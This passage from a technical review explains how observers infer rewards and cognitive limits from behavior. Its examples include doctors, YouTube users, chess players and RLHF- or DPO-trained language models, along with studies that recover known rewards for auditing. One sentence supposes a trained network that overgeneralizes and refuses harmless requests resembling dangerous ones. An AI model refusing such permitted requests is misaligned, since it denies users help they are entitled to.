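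| Recognition complexity | The agent's next belief, and a fixed prior over beliefs | η |

The agent maximizes its reward minus the three penalties. Decision complexity is the penalty used in the capacity-limited model, and it produces the same choice formula, with α in place of λ and the belief *z* in place of the state.

Specification complexity affects what the agent assumes about its environment. When it considers action *a*, the weight it puts on a model *m* is

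σ(m|z,a) ∝ σ₀(m) exp(K(z,a,m)/β)

Here σ₀ is the neutral distribution and K is the value of the action if model *m* is correct. An agent with a positive β gives extra weight to models in which it does well, so Jarrett and colleagues interpret 1/β as optimism. Suppose a doctor's neutral distribution makes a test equally likely to be 60% or 80% accurate, and the more accurate test would be worth 2 more to her. If β is 1.25, she puts 83% of the weight on the more accurate test. If β is 1,000, she weights the two almost equally. A negative β would make her pessimistic.

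A high price on recognition complexity makes surprising evidence unpleasant, so the doctor settles on a diagnosis before further tests can move her belief.

To infer the prices, the observer needs the probability of the recorded actions given the recorded test results. Its logarithm is a sum over the steps of the record:

log P(actions | observations) = Σ_t log π(a_t|z_t)

The record doesn't include the beliefs z_t, but the observer can reconstruct them. Starting from a guess at α, β and η, the observer computes the agent's values and policy, then updates the belief after each test result in turn, as the agent would have. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling repeats this for many guesses and returns a range of plausible prices.

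In these experiments, Jarrett and colleagues set the reward in advance instead of inferring it, because an investigator can often state what a correct diagnosis ought to be worth and wants to know how far doctors fall short of pursuing it. Fixing the reward also gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone can't determine both a reward and a planner.

### Two doctors who stop too early

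Jarrett and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 simulated diagnoses. Half the patients have a disease. At each step, the doctor can monitor the patient, which has a reward of −1 and gives a test result that is right 70% of the time, or stop and declare a diagnosis. The reward is 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one, so the ratio of wrong to correct is −3.60. Each step of delay reduces later rewards by 5%.

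An unbiased doctor who knows the test's accuracy should wait for a third positive result before declaring the patient ill. After two positive results she is 84% sure, and stopping is worth 2.9 on average while continuing is worth 3.2, so a small bias is enough to make her stop early.

Two of the simulated doctors have such a bias, and both declare the patient ill after two positive results. One is optimistic (β = 1.25) and overestimates the strength of the test evidence. If she took the tests to be 80% accurate, two positive results would make her 94% sure, slightly more than three positive results would justify at the tests' true accuracy. The other reads the evidence correctly, but her high penalty for changing her beliefs (η = 75) lowers the certainty she requires for a diagnosis.

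Ordinary reward inference assumes that the doctors have no biases, so it has to explain the early diagnoses with the reward. It returned ratios of −2.70 ± 0.31 for the optimist and −2.60 ± 0.29 for the other doctor. These values are consistent with its assumption, because an unbiased doctor would do best to stop after two positive results if the penalty for a wrong diagnosis were less than about 32. A hospital that believed the estimates would conclude that both doctors care about a quarter less about misdiagnosis than they should, and it couldn't tell the doctors apart. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the true reward and inferred β and η instead, the estimates for the two doctors were clearly different. This difference matters in practice because telling the optimist how accurate the test is would probably help her, while the other doctor already knows.

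This is good evidence that a wrong observation model distorts inferred rewards. It is weaker evidence for the three-price model, because that model generated the data and was compared only with a perfectly rational agent.

The simulation provides no evidence for default bias. Jarrett and colleagues suggest clinical guidelines as an example of a default, but their simulation used a uniform one, which turns the choice formula into a Boltzmann formula. The three penalty coefficients do allow for errors that simple Boltzmann noise can't produce, but those errors come from distorted beliefs, not from a habit of choosing one action.

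### Records of Alzheimer's patients

Jarrett and colleagues then fitted the model to records of 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study that collected data every six months. The patient's state is normal function, mild impairment or dementia. At each visit, the clinician decides whether to order an MRI scan, which shows whether the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is high, average or low. The clinician also sees the result of a cognitive test that every patient takes. They set a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for reaching more than 90% certainty about the patient's state.

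Jarrett and colleagues estimated β at 3.86 for all patients together, which indicates optimism. The estimate was 602 for patients with ApoE4 (a genetic risk factor), 921 for women, and 2,265 for patients over 75. They conclude that clinicians are less optimistic about these patients, and note that this agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk.

The three large values of β all describe a nearly neutral clinician. If one model of the disease is worth 5 more to her than another, she gives it 3.7 times its neutral weight relative to the other at a β of 3.86, but less than 1% extra at 602. In the simulation, Jarrett and colleagues treated a β of 1,000 as neutral. The search also ran over the logarithm of β, so it could return only positive values and could never find a pessimistic clinician, whose β would be negative. A clinician who was pessimistic about older patients would probably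 look neutral in this fit.

The uniform default matters more here than in the simulation because real clinicians have routines. Suppose they order scans at 80% of visits regardless of the patient, and α is 1. In a model with a uniform default, that routine looks like an extra value of ln 4, or about 1.4, per scan, which is larger than the penalty for a scan. The reward is fixed, so the fit can account for the routine only by changing the prices. Some of the estimated optimism could therefore be habit. The records also come from a research study, so some scans may reflect its schedule more than clinicians' judgment.

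The clinicians' true reward is also unknown. A clinician who values certainty at 5 instead of 2.5 would order more scans than the model predicts, and the difference would appear in the fit as a bias. This is the reverse of the problem in the simulation, where a wrong assumption about biases distorted the inferred reward. Jarrett and colleagues describe their estimates as an "as-if" interpretation of behavior and don't claim to explain how clinicians actually think.

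### Comments on YouTube

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, also inferred rewards. Their data covered 140,000 videos posted between 2007 and 2015 on 25,000 channels, with more than 9 million users. Each agent is a group of users who comment on one kind of video. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action is the group's commenting after two days, sorted into six types by whether there were more than 100 comments and whether the likes and dislikes were mostly positive, neutral or negative.

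A study of YouTube videos applied Caplin and Dean's revealed-preference test to the videos grouped in two ways. In the first, a neural network sorted the videos into four clusters by title and thumbnail, and the test compared gaming videos with all others inside each cluster. All four clusters passed when the cost of information could take any form, but only one passed with the Shannon cost. The second grouping used YouTube's 18 categories, which were compared in pairs. Ten categories, which contain 90% of the videos, passed with an unrestricted cost, and two passed with the Shannon cost.

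A pass means less here than in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows the pay, because the computer could choose a separate reward function for each category. A constant reward always passes, and so do some less trivial ones. If every type of comment occurs in both states, an observer can apply the inverse formula, λ ln p(s|a), to each category separately. With the resulting rewards, both categories in a pair are optimal under a single Shannon cost, provided they have the same mix of states, as the test assumes. No category should therefore fail the test's inequalities. The failures must come from a further restriction on the rewards or from the numerical search, so the count of ten out of 18 depends on those as well as on the users.

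Hoiles and colleagues argue that even the failures were close to passing. On average, a failing pair of categories passed once the inequalities were relaxed by 0.0012 relative to the size of the rewards, while passing pairs had an average margin of 0.007. They also report that 90% of the passing pairs come within 0.057 of satisfying the Shannon cost, but that measure is a ratio of squared lengths. Its square root is 0.24, so the rewards in those pairs had to depart from the Shannon formula by up to about a quarter of the size of its information term, which is a rather loose fit.

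The inferred rewards suggest that users prefer commenting on popular videos, but a simpler explanation is that these videos have more viewers who might comment. Hoiles and colleagues fitted a curve in which a video with *v* views gets about 0.023 × v^0.88 comments, which gives 76 comments at 10,000 views and 100 at about 13,600. The cutoff between few and many comments (100) is therefore close to the cutoff between few and many views (10,000). Even if every viewer were equally likely to comment on any video, users as a group would appear to prefer popular ones.

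Hoiles and colleagues also report that the inferred rewards predict commenting behavior with 83% accuracy. They inferred rewards from 80% of the data and predicted the action with the highest reward in each state. They then compared each prediction with the action most strongly associated with that state in the other 20%. Nine categories and two states gave 18 predictions, of which 15 were right about whether there would be many comments or few. A rule that predicts many comments for videos with many views and few for the rest would have been right in 16.

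The model predicted the exact type of comments in five of 18 cases. Always predicting many neutral comments for popular videos and few positive comments for unpopular ones would have been right in 13, although picking that rule requires seeing the results first. Hoiles and colleagues' full model had a mean squared error of 2.45, against 3.85 for a version without the cost of attention. Including the cost may therefore improve the predictions, but neither version clearly beats a rule that ignores rewards.

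### Inferring how far an agent plans

Jacob and colleagues fitted a rival kind of limit, in which agents stop planning too soon. Their latent inference budget model extends the fixed-depth model by treating the amount of planning as unknown. At each step the agent draws a budget *b* from a distribution that the observer has to estimate along with the reward:

P(a|s) = Σ_b p(b) π(a|s; U, b)

Jacob and colleagues fit this without running the planner separately for every possible budget. They use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any moment. A search that looks 20 moves ahead has already computed what it would have chosen after looking one, two or ten moves ahead, so a single run at the largest budget also gives the observer the choices for all the smaller ones.

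They tested the model on three kinds of data:

- In a simulated maze with five exits, each worth a different amount, five agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The agents judged the positions at the edge of their search by a rule based on the exits' rewards and their distance, ignoring the walls.
- In a color game, 948 pairs of people played a total of 46,994 rounds. The speaker described one of three colors, and the listener had to pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other person, such as calling a purplish color "blue" because another option is more purple.
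- In online chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines before moving. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves and fitted the budgets to another 75,000.

The table gives the percentage of actions predicted correctly or, for the color game, the percentage of target colors identified correctly. In the fits to human data, each group of players or rounds has its own estimated budget distribution.

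| Data | Budget model | Rival | Rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (simulated) | 44 | Boltzmann | 20 |
| Color game, grouped by players' success | 84.0 | Boltzmann | 83.9 |
| Color game, grouped by difficulty | 82.7 | Boltzmann | 83.5 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 44.17 | Exploration weight | 43.77 |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | 44.17 | Exploration weight | 43.84 |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | 44.15 | Exploration weight | 43.61 |

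The large margin in the maze is misleading because Jacob and colleagues generated the data from the budget model, as a check that the method works, and the competing Boltzmann model was weak. It valued each move by the best exit reachable afterward, however long the route, so if paths can double back, every move in a connected maze has the same value. Its 20% accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four directions.

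In the maze, the method recovered the agents' budgets. The inferred distributions matched the true ones almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann temperatures barely differed among the five agents. Rewards were harder to recover. Because the budgets were right, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to errors in the inferred rewards. Some prediction errors were unavoidable, though. The agents chose partly at random, so even an observer who knew everything about them would mispredict some moves.

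On human data, the two approaches performed similarly. They tied in the color game, where a listener who took every word literally scored 83.3%, leaving little for any model of reasoning to explain. In chess, the budget model was consistently 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points ahead of a model that used the same search but varied how much weight the search gives to exploring. This model, used instead of a Boltzmann model, was the most successful existing way to capture differences among players.

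The inferred budgets were more informative than the accuracy figures. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Jacob and colleagues did not build into the model any assumption that stronger players or longer games should involve more search, so these trends support the idea that the budget measures something real about planning. The exploration weight showed a similar but weaker trend.

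Chess also shows that a planning limit and a default can work together. The search starts from a policy that the neural network learned by imitating human moves. Players with small budgets mostly follow that policy, while players with larger budgets depart from it when the search finds a better move. This resembles the capacity-limited model, but the chess default changes with each position, which could let an observer explain any behavior without a reward. Jacob and colleagues limit that freedom by learning the policy from a much larger set of games before they fit the budgets. They also know that the players want to win, so they can test how players think without having to infer the reward.

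### Users who forget

A person may also make poor choices because of what they have forgotten. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user whose memories decay and who acts sensibly on what is left. The model is meant for AI assistants that must work out in real time why a person seems to be making mistakes.

The test uses a simulated T-shaped maze. The user starts in a hallway, looks at an object in a room at the bottom, and then has to walk to the arm of the T that has the same object. The user earns more for finishing sooner. At each step, each memory of seeing the object is replaced by a blank with probability θ. The user computes a belief from the remaining memories and takes the best action given that belief and rate of forgetting, with a little Boltzmann noise.

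Memory limits produce mistakes that look purposeful. With perfect memory, the user looks once and goes to the correct arm. With θ at 0.4, the user stays to look at the object several times. At 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, looking is pointless, so the user picks an arm at random. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the user who goes back likes being in the bottom room.

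Zhu and colleagues infer θ with nested particle filtering, which keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each, a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. Whenever the user moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. The error in the estimate of θ had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and after 100 steps it averaged 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. In between, the algorithm sometimes could not distinguish nearby values, such as θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, because users with different memories often make the same moves.

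Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind the user of the object or, for a larger penalty, tell the user where to go. The assistant mostly left users alone when θ was 0.3 or lower. It gave more reminders to moderately forgetful users and gave directions to those with θ of 0.9 or more, who would forget a reminder immediately.

The simulated users followed the same model that the algorithm fitted, and the observer already knew the reward, the layout of the maze and how memories decay. The experiment tested no alternative models. The accuracy therefore shows that behavior contains enough information to identify a memory limit if the observer has everything else right.

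Forgetting also limits policy complexity, since users can't act on information they have forgotten. The resulting behavior can even look like a default. If the object matched the right-hand arm in 90% of trials, a forgetful user would tend to go right, as a capacity-limited agent would. Reminders would help the forgetful user, but an agent that knows where the object is and doesn't use that knowledge would still go right too often. A record of reminders and responses could therefore separate the two explanations when a record of unaided choices might not.

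### What a good fit can show without the true reward

Researchers can use field records to rank observation models by how well they predict held-out choices. This test can't confirm a reward, because a habit and a liking can produce the same choices. Outside evidence can help check the inferred planning budgets. In chess, the budgets agree with players' ratings and time limits, which are independent measures of how much a player is likely to plan. Neither the YouTube study nor the clinical one has an independent measure of what people wanted.

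A more demanding check would fit a model to one part of a record and predict another part where circumstances differ. The Alzheimer's data allow this, since dementia is more common among older patients. An observer could estimate α, β and η from patients under 75, then use the same values to predict which patients over 75 would get scans. Jarrett and colleagues instead estimated β separately for each group, so any difference between the groups appeared as a difference in optimism. Part of that difference could equally come from a default that had adapted to how often each group needs scans.

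None of the four studies compares all three observation models on the same data.

| Study | Reward | Limit in the fitted model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues | Fixed in advance | Prices on information, uniform default | A perfectly rational agent |
| Hoiles and colleagues | Inferred | Cost of attention | The same model without the cost |
| Jacob and colleagues | Inferred in the maze, known in chess | Amount of planning | Boltzmann, or a search with a different exploration weight |
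| Zhu and colleagues | Known | Memory decay | Nothing |

The Alzheimer's records would suit a comparison of three models because there are only two actions and the effects of a scan last beyond the visit. Jarrett and colleagues' method gives a Boltzmann model when its other two biases are switched off and its default is uniform. Replacing the uniform default with the clinicians' overall rate of ordering scans gives the capacity-limited model, and letting the clinician consider only the next one or two visits gives a fixed-depth model. All three would use the same assumed reward, so any difference in how well they predicted scans for new patients would have to come from their assumptions about how clinicians err.

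## Networks trained with a penalty for leaving a default

Developers train some artificial neural networks with a penalty for leaving a default policy and choose the size of that penalty, whereas an observer of doctors or chess players has to guess whether something like it shapes their choices. If training finds the best policy for the penalized objective, the capacity-limited formula describes the network by construction. The developers also know the reward, so researchers can check an observer's inferences against it.

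### The default behind each penalty

The simplest penalty is an entropy bonus. In each state, developers add λ times the entropy of the network's action probabilities to its reward, usually to keep it trying different actions. With *n* actions, this entropy equals ln *n* minus the probabilities' KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The bonus therefore has the same effect as a penalty for leaving a uniform default, and it makes the network a Boltzmann agent.

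Developers of language models often penalize the KL divergence from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same network. The default is then the reference model's behavior on the same prompt. With a penalty on the mutual information between states and actions, the default is instead the network's own average behavior.

Suppose developers train a network to do the inspector's job with λ at 0.455, and the reference for the KL penalty is an earlier network that passes 95% of sound parts and 60% of cracked ones.

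| Penalty | Default | Passes sound parts | Passes cracked parts | With a very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Uniform | 90% | 10% | Passes half of all parts |
| KL to a reference | The reference's behavior on the same part | 99.4% | 14% | Passes 95% of sound parts and 60% of cracked ones |
| Mutual information | The network's own average | 98.4% | 44% | Passes every part |

A large KL penalty makes the network behave like its reference, which already treats sound and cracked parts differently. A language model used as a reference gives very different answers to questions about Paris and questions about plumbing, and the trained network can keep those differences without incurring any penalty. The penalty measures how far training has moved the network from its reference, not how much its actions depend on the state, so it doesn't make the network insensitive to the state.

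An observer who could choose any state-dependent default could explain any behavior. But the developers fix the default before they train on the reward, so an observer who knows the default can't adjust it to fit the behavior.

### Reading the reward from two networks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known use of the KL penalty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on human demonstrations. People then compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, developers adjust the language model to maximize

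Σ_y π(y|x) U(x,y) − λ KL(π(·|x)‖ref(·|x))

The prompt *x* is the state, and the whole response *y* is the action. Most papers write β where this formula has λ. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, with the reference's probabilities as the default. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves it for the reward:

U(x,y) = λ [ln π(y|x) − ln ref(y|x)] + λ ln Z(x)

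Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when comparing their rewards. If λ is 0.1 and training doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, the reward of the first is higher by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14.

A Boltzmann observer would infer rewards from the probabilities alone and ignore the reference. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response of 200 tokens has a log probability 69 nats below that of a response of 100 tokens. The observer would conclude that the longer response's reward is 6.9 lower, about 50 times the real difference in the example above.

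The same identity is behind direct preference optimization, or DPO, which skips the reward model. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, retrace the derivation. It assumes that a person prefers response *w* to response *l* with probability σ(U(x,w) − U(x,l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options and a temperature of 1. Substituting the identity for U makes Z(x) cancel and leaves a training loss with no separate reward:

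−ln σ(λ ln [π(w|x)/ref(w|x)] − λ ln [π(l|x)/ref(l|x)])

DPO uses two observation models. It describes the people who compare responses with a Boltzmann model, and the network with a capacity-limited formula whose default depends on the prompt. In a network trained this way, the scaled log ratio of the network's probabilities to the default's is the reward by definition, but it may still match people's preferences poorly.

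The identity applies to whole responses. For a single token, λ times the log ratio equals how much the token changes the network's expected net value. If developers reward only correct final answers, a token such as "first" can have a high ratio because responses that begin with it tend to reach correct answers. From a single token, the observer recovers a difference in value, as in any problem where actions affect later states.

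Single tokens also cause a practical problem. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference in log probability between two language models as an implicit reward and finds that very unlikely tokens distort it. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 90% has a log ratio of 2.2. The paper multiplies each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, which reduces the first to almost nothing and the second to 1.1. The weighted ratio is a useful summary of where the two models differ, but it is no longer the reward in the formula.

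### When the log ratio is not the reward

The identity is exact only for a network that has reached the optimum of the objective the observer assumes, and training usually stops before that point. Training also relies on responses sampled from the network, so the reward of a response with a probability of one in a billion almost never affects training directly. The log ratio of such a response can stay near zero whatever its reward.

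The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Suppose the reward favors refusing dangerous requests, and the network also starts to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. The log ratio then assigns a positive reward to refusing these harmless requests, although the reward model may have scored those refusals badly.

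An observer may also assume the wrong reference. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* allows either the fine-tuned model or the pretrained base model, while *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* says the reference is typically the fine-tuned one. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) names the base model as the typical reference and builds an implicit reward from publicly released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. If the developers used the fine-tuned model instead, the recovered reward contains an extra term, λ ln [fine-tuned/base], and everything the network learned from demonstrations looks like something it was rewarded for. This is the same confound between default and reward, but the developers could resolve it by saying which network they used.

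The penalty may be missing or different. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary roughly with the training goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview from August, lists a KL term to a reference as part of RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each training update. For training models to reason, it describes a newer method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. The overview's summary of GRPO-style training mentions no reference.

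Some GRPO recipes penalize KL divergence from the network's initial version, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, citing evidence that removing the penalty can improve performance. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-reward responses, even if their rewards are only slightly higher, and the log ratios are infinite. In practice, training ends before the network reaches that point, so the log ratios depend on how long training lasted.

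Developers can also restrain training without a fixed default. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) discusses a rule that blocks further change on a token once the network's KL divergence from its pre-update version passes a threshold. This rule limits how fast the network changes but doesn't determine where it ends up.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference to the current network during long training. If the network reached its optimum before each reset and the reward stayed the same, each phase would multiply the probabilities by exp(U/λ) again. After five phases, an observer who used the original reference would overestimate every difference in reward by a factor of five.

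The penalty can also use a different measure of distance. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that GRPO usually uses KL(π‖ref), and argues that this neglected choice affects how diverse the network's responses remain. The choice also affects the inferred reward. If the penalty is KL(ref‖π) instead, the best policy satisfies U = c − λ ref/π, where *c* is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose training made one response ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely. Their rewards differ by 9.9λ, but an observer using the log ratio would infer a difference of 4.6λ.

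An observer has good reason to expect that developers used a KL penalty when they trained a model on human preferences with PPO, but has to ask the developers of a reasoning model whether they used one.

### Recovering rewards that researchers chose

The observer can use the identity without knowing the networks' probabilities. Suppose the observer has two responses to a prompt, one from the trained network and one from its reference, but doesn't know which is which. Under the formula, the odds that response 1 came from the trained network are exp((U₁ − U₂)/λ). The observer can therefore train a classifier to tell the two networks' responses apart and read the rewards, in units of λ, from its scores.

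Three studies have trained language models on rewards the researchers knew and then tried to recover those rewards. Their percentages count different things.

| Study | Trained models | Known reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Low toxicity | Labels 84% and 89% of sentences correctly as toxic or not |
| Bou and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Low toxicity | Picks the trained model's response in 75% and 77% of pairs |
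| Bou and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Helpfulness | Picks the trained model's response in 73% of pairs for both |
| *IR³* | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Five reward models | Agrees with the known reward on 84% to 88% of pairs |

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) looked for a reward that scores non-toxic responses from the trained network well above toxic ones from the original network, rather than using the log ratio. Choosing the examples by toxicity largely reveals the reward, so the method's accuracy is weaker evidence of what can be inferred from behavior than it seems. On a 70-million-parameter network whose RLHF had gone badly, the method was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They also found eight reward functions for one network that separated toxic from non-toxic sentences about equally well but gave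 them quite different scores, with some mainly penalizing toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compared the trained network's responses with the original network's and inferred a distribution of possible rewards. Their Bradley–Terry likelihood is the classifier described above. The classifier cannot reach 100% accuracy, because the two networks often produce equally harmless text. The original networks gave toxic responses to 12–26% of risky prompts. If the test pairs were similar, an observer who knew only whether each response was toxic could pick the trained network's response at most about 63% of the time. The inferred reward did better, so it must also reflect finer differences in toxicity or side effects of training.

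They split their data into five rounds, with each round starting from the distribution that the previous one produced. Compared with a single round, this made the distribution far narrower but left pairwise accuracy at about 75%. A narrower distribution means a more confident observer, but an observer with a wrong observation model also becomes confident. The number of rounds mattered more when they trained a new network on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the network avoided toxicity by producing incoherent fragments. With rewards from later rounds, its responses were fluent and about as non-toxic as those of a network trained on the real reward.

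*IR³* reports the closest match. For each of many prompts, its observer had to pick out the trained network's response from a set that also contained four by the original network. The rank correlation between recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models and averaged 0.87, so the 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best case. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000.

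The paper also reports results for new networks trained on the recovered rewards. On the known reward, the original network scored 2.15, the network trained on that reward scored 4.55, and the one trained on the recovered reward scored 4.41, or 94% of the possible gain. Imitating the trained network's responses achieved 68%. DPO, which fits the log ratio inside the new network without producing a separate reward, achieved 99%.

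These results support the reading under favorable conditions. The observers had samples from the original network, and the KL penalty was known in both *IR³* and the study by Bou and colleagues. None of the studies included a Boltzmann observer without the original network as a control, so they don't measure how much correcting for the default contributes. The models are also small by current standards.

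### Penalizing mutual information

The KL penalty to a reference produces a default that depends on the prompt, so these language models don't test the default that is central to the capacity-limited model. Tutunov and colleagues try to connect the two by starting with a prior over responses that ignores the prompt and letting training choose it. The prior then becomes an adapted default, and the penalty applies to the mutual information between prompts and responses. A language model trained this way would be pushed toward stock answers that suit many prompts, much as the inspector is pushed toward passing parts.

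They then fix the prior, repeat the DPO derivation with it in place of the reference, and show that different priors reproduce eight existing algorithms. Standard DPO uses the reference model's probabilities as the prior. R-DPO, a variant that discourages long responses, uses a prior that makes them less likely than the reference does. SimPO, which has no reference model, scores a response by its average log probability per token.

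The derivation unifies these algorithms less than it appears to. All eight priors depend on the prompt, so the penalty is no longer mutual information. The prior for SimPO also depends on the network being trained and on whether people preferred the response. Any algorithm that compares responses by a score *s* fits a framework this flexible, because a prior proportional to π(y|x) exp(−s(x,y)/λ) reproduces the algorithm. SimPO can be interpreted more simply as a Boltzmann model with a uniform default and a correction for length.

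Tutunov and colleagues also propose training the prior and the network together, since this can only lower the loss. But the preference loss falls whenever the prior gives preferred responses less probability and rejected ones more, even if the network doesn't change. A network that often produces preferred responses should have an adapted default that favors them, so minimizing this loss can move the prior in the wrong direction. The paper reports no experiments.

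In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) train agents with an adapted default. Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, uses a table of estimated values instead of a neural network. It modifies SARSA, a standard method that updates the value of each action using the reward and the value of the next action the agent takes. MI-SARSA subtracts λ ln [π(a|s)/p(a)] from each reward, where the default p(a) is a running average of the agent's action frequencies.

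The experiments used two grid mazes. In Frozen Lake, reaching the goal earns 10, falling into a hole loses 10, and each step loses 1. In Cliff Walking, each step loses 1 and stepping off the cliff loses 100. The experiments varied λ from 0 to 5 and averaged results over 50 random seeds. Agents with higher policy complexity earned more reward in both mazes. The heavily penalized agents still responded to the state near holes and cliffs, where a mistake loses a lot of reward, and relied more on their default elsewhere.

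Wu and Sims also moved agents through a sequence of 20 related mazes, with 100 episodes in each. Performance dropped sharply after each switch when the penalty was small, and less when it was larger. The smaller drop is weak evidence that a default makes behavior transfer better, because the penalized agents also earned less by the end of each maze, which left their returns less room to fall. An agent that never learned anything would show no drop. When the penalty was strong enough, returns rose across a switch, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents that were still learning.

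Their agent also doesn't follow the exact capacity-limited formula. It applies a softmax (the Boltzmann formula) with a separate temperature T to values that already include the penalty. Once those values settle, the policy satisfies

π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(λ/(T+λ)) exp(Q(s,a)/(T+λ))

Here Q is the value before the penalty on the current action. The default has its full weight only when λ is much larger than T, and when λ is zero the agent is a Boltzmann agent. An inspector with λ and T both at 0.2275 would pass 94.6% of sound parts and 18% of cracked ones, between the Boltzmann and capacity-limited rates. If an observer subtracted the full default, the inferred advantage of passing over rejecting would be 0.69 for sound parts and −1.31 for cracked ones, instead of the true +1 and −1. The observer would wrongly infer that the inspector likes rejecting parts.

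### A penalty in training and a limit afterward

The penalties in these objectives apply only during training, so a finished language model doesn't lose reward for departing from its reference. Its objective also doesn't restrict the information it can use to choose a response. Developers choose λ, so two identical networks can have different values of λ.

To infer the reward, an observer needs only the policy that training produced. To predict what the network will do next, the observer must also consider that its weights are fixed after training. A person with limited capacity can attend more closely when the stakes double, but a trained network makes the same choices unless the stakes are part of its input. If cracked parts become common after training, a network with an adapted default will keep passing 44% of them until someone retrains it. The predictions for changed stakes and changed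 mixes of parts, which distinguish the observation models in theory, therefore apply to networks that developers retrain under the new conditions.

A penalty on actions also makes it harder to infer what the network represents internally. The network may represent a crack in full detail and still pass the part, because rejecting the part wasn't worth the penalty during training. A network too small to detect cracks could have the same error rates. Researchers could distinguish these cases by continuing training on the same reward without the penalty. If the penalty caused the errors, they should disappear quickly, while a network that can't detect cracks would keep making them. The test isn't perfect, since further training can also teach a network to detect something it previously missed.

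## Tests on trained networks

Few developers train networks with a penalty on mutual information, so experiments are needed to test whether the capacity-limited model describes a network's behavior. Researchers have applied this model or the competing Boltzmann model to image classifiers, maze-running agents and language models. None of these researchers fitted all three observation models to the same network.

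### Image classifiers that pass the revealed-preference test

Caplin and Dean's revealed-preference test asks whether some rewards and some cost of information could explain an agent's choices in several decision problems. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) applies the test to five architectures of convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. The networks sorted the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, into ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. In the test, the state is an image's true class and the action is the label the network gives it.

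Twenty networks of the same architecture took the place of the decision problems. The first trained for 10 epochs (full passes through the training images), the second for 20, and so on up to 200. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy repeated this with three schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They ran two versions of the test on each group of 20:

- In the looser version, each network has its own reward function, and all 20 share one cost of information.
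- In the stricter version, all 20 share one reward function, and each network multiplies the shared cost by its own factor, which works like λ.

All 15 groups passed both versions of the test. The margin, or how far the inequalities could tighten before a group failed, averaged 0.0087 in the looser version and 0.0004 in the stricter one. In the looser version, it was about 0.0035 for LeNet and AlexNet, the two oldest architectures, and 0.0122 for VGG16, ResNet-50 and Network-in-Network.

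The looser version could not have failed, because all the networks faced the same mix of images and gave every label some probability. Under those conditions, as with the YouTube categories, the inverse formula gives each network rewards that pass. Even a network that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would pass, with rewards that favor the swapped labels. The margin is also positive for any group of networks that differ from one another. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note that the margin is zero when the outputs carry no information about the image, so a larger margin mostly shows that the labels are more informative.

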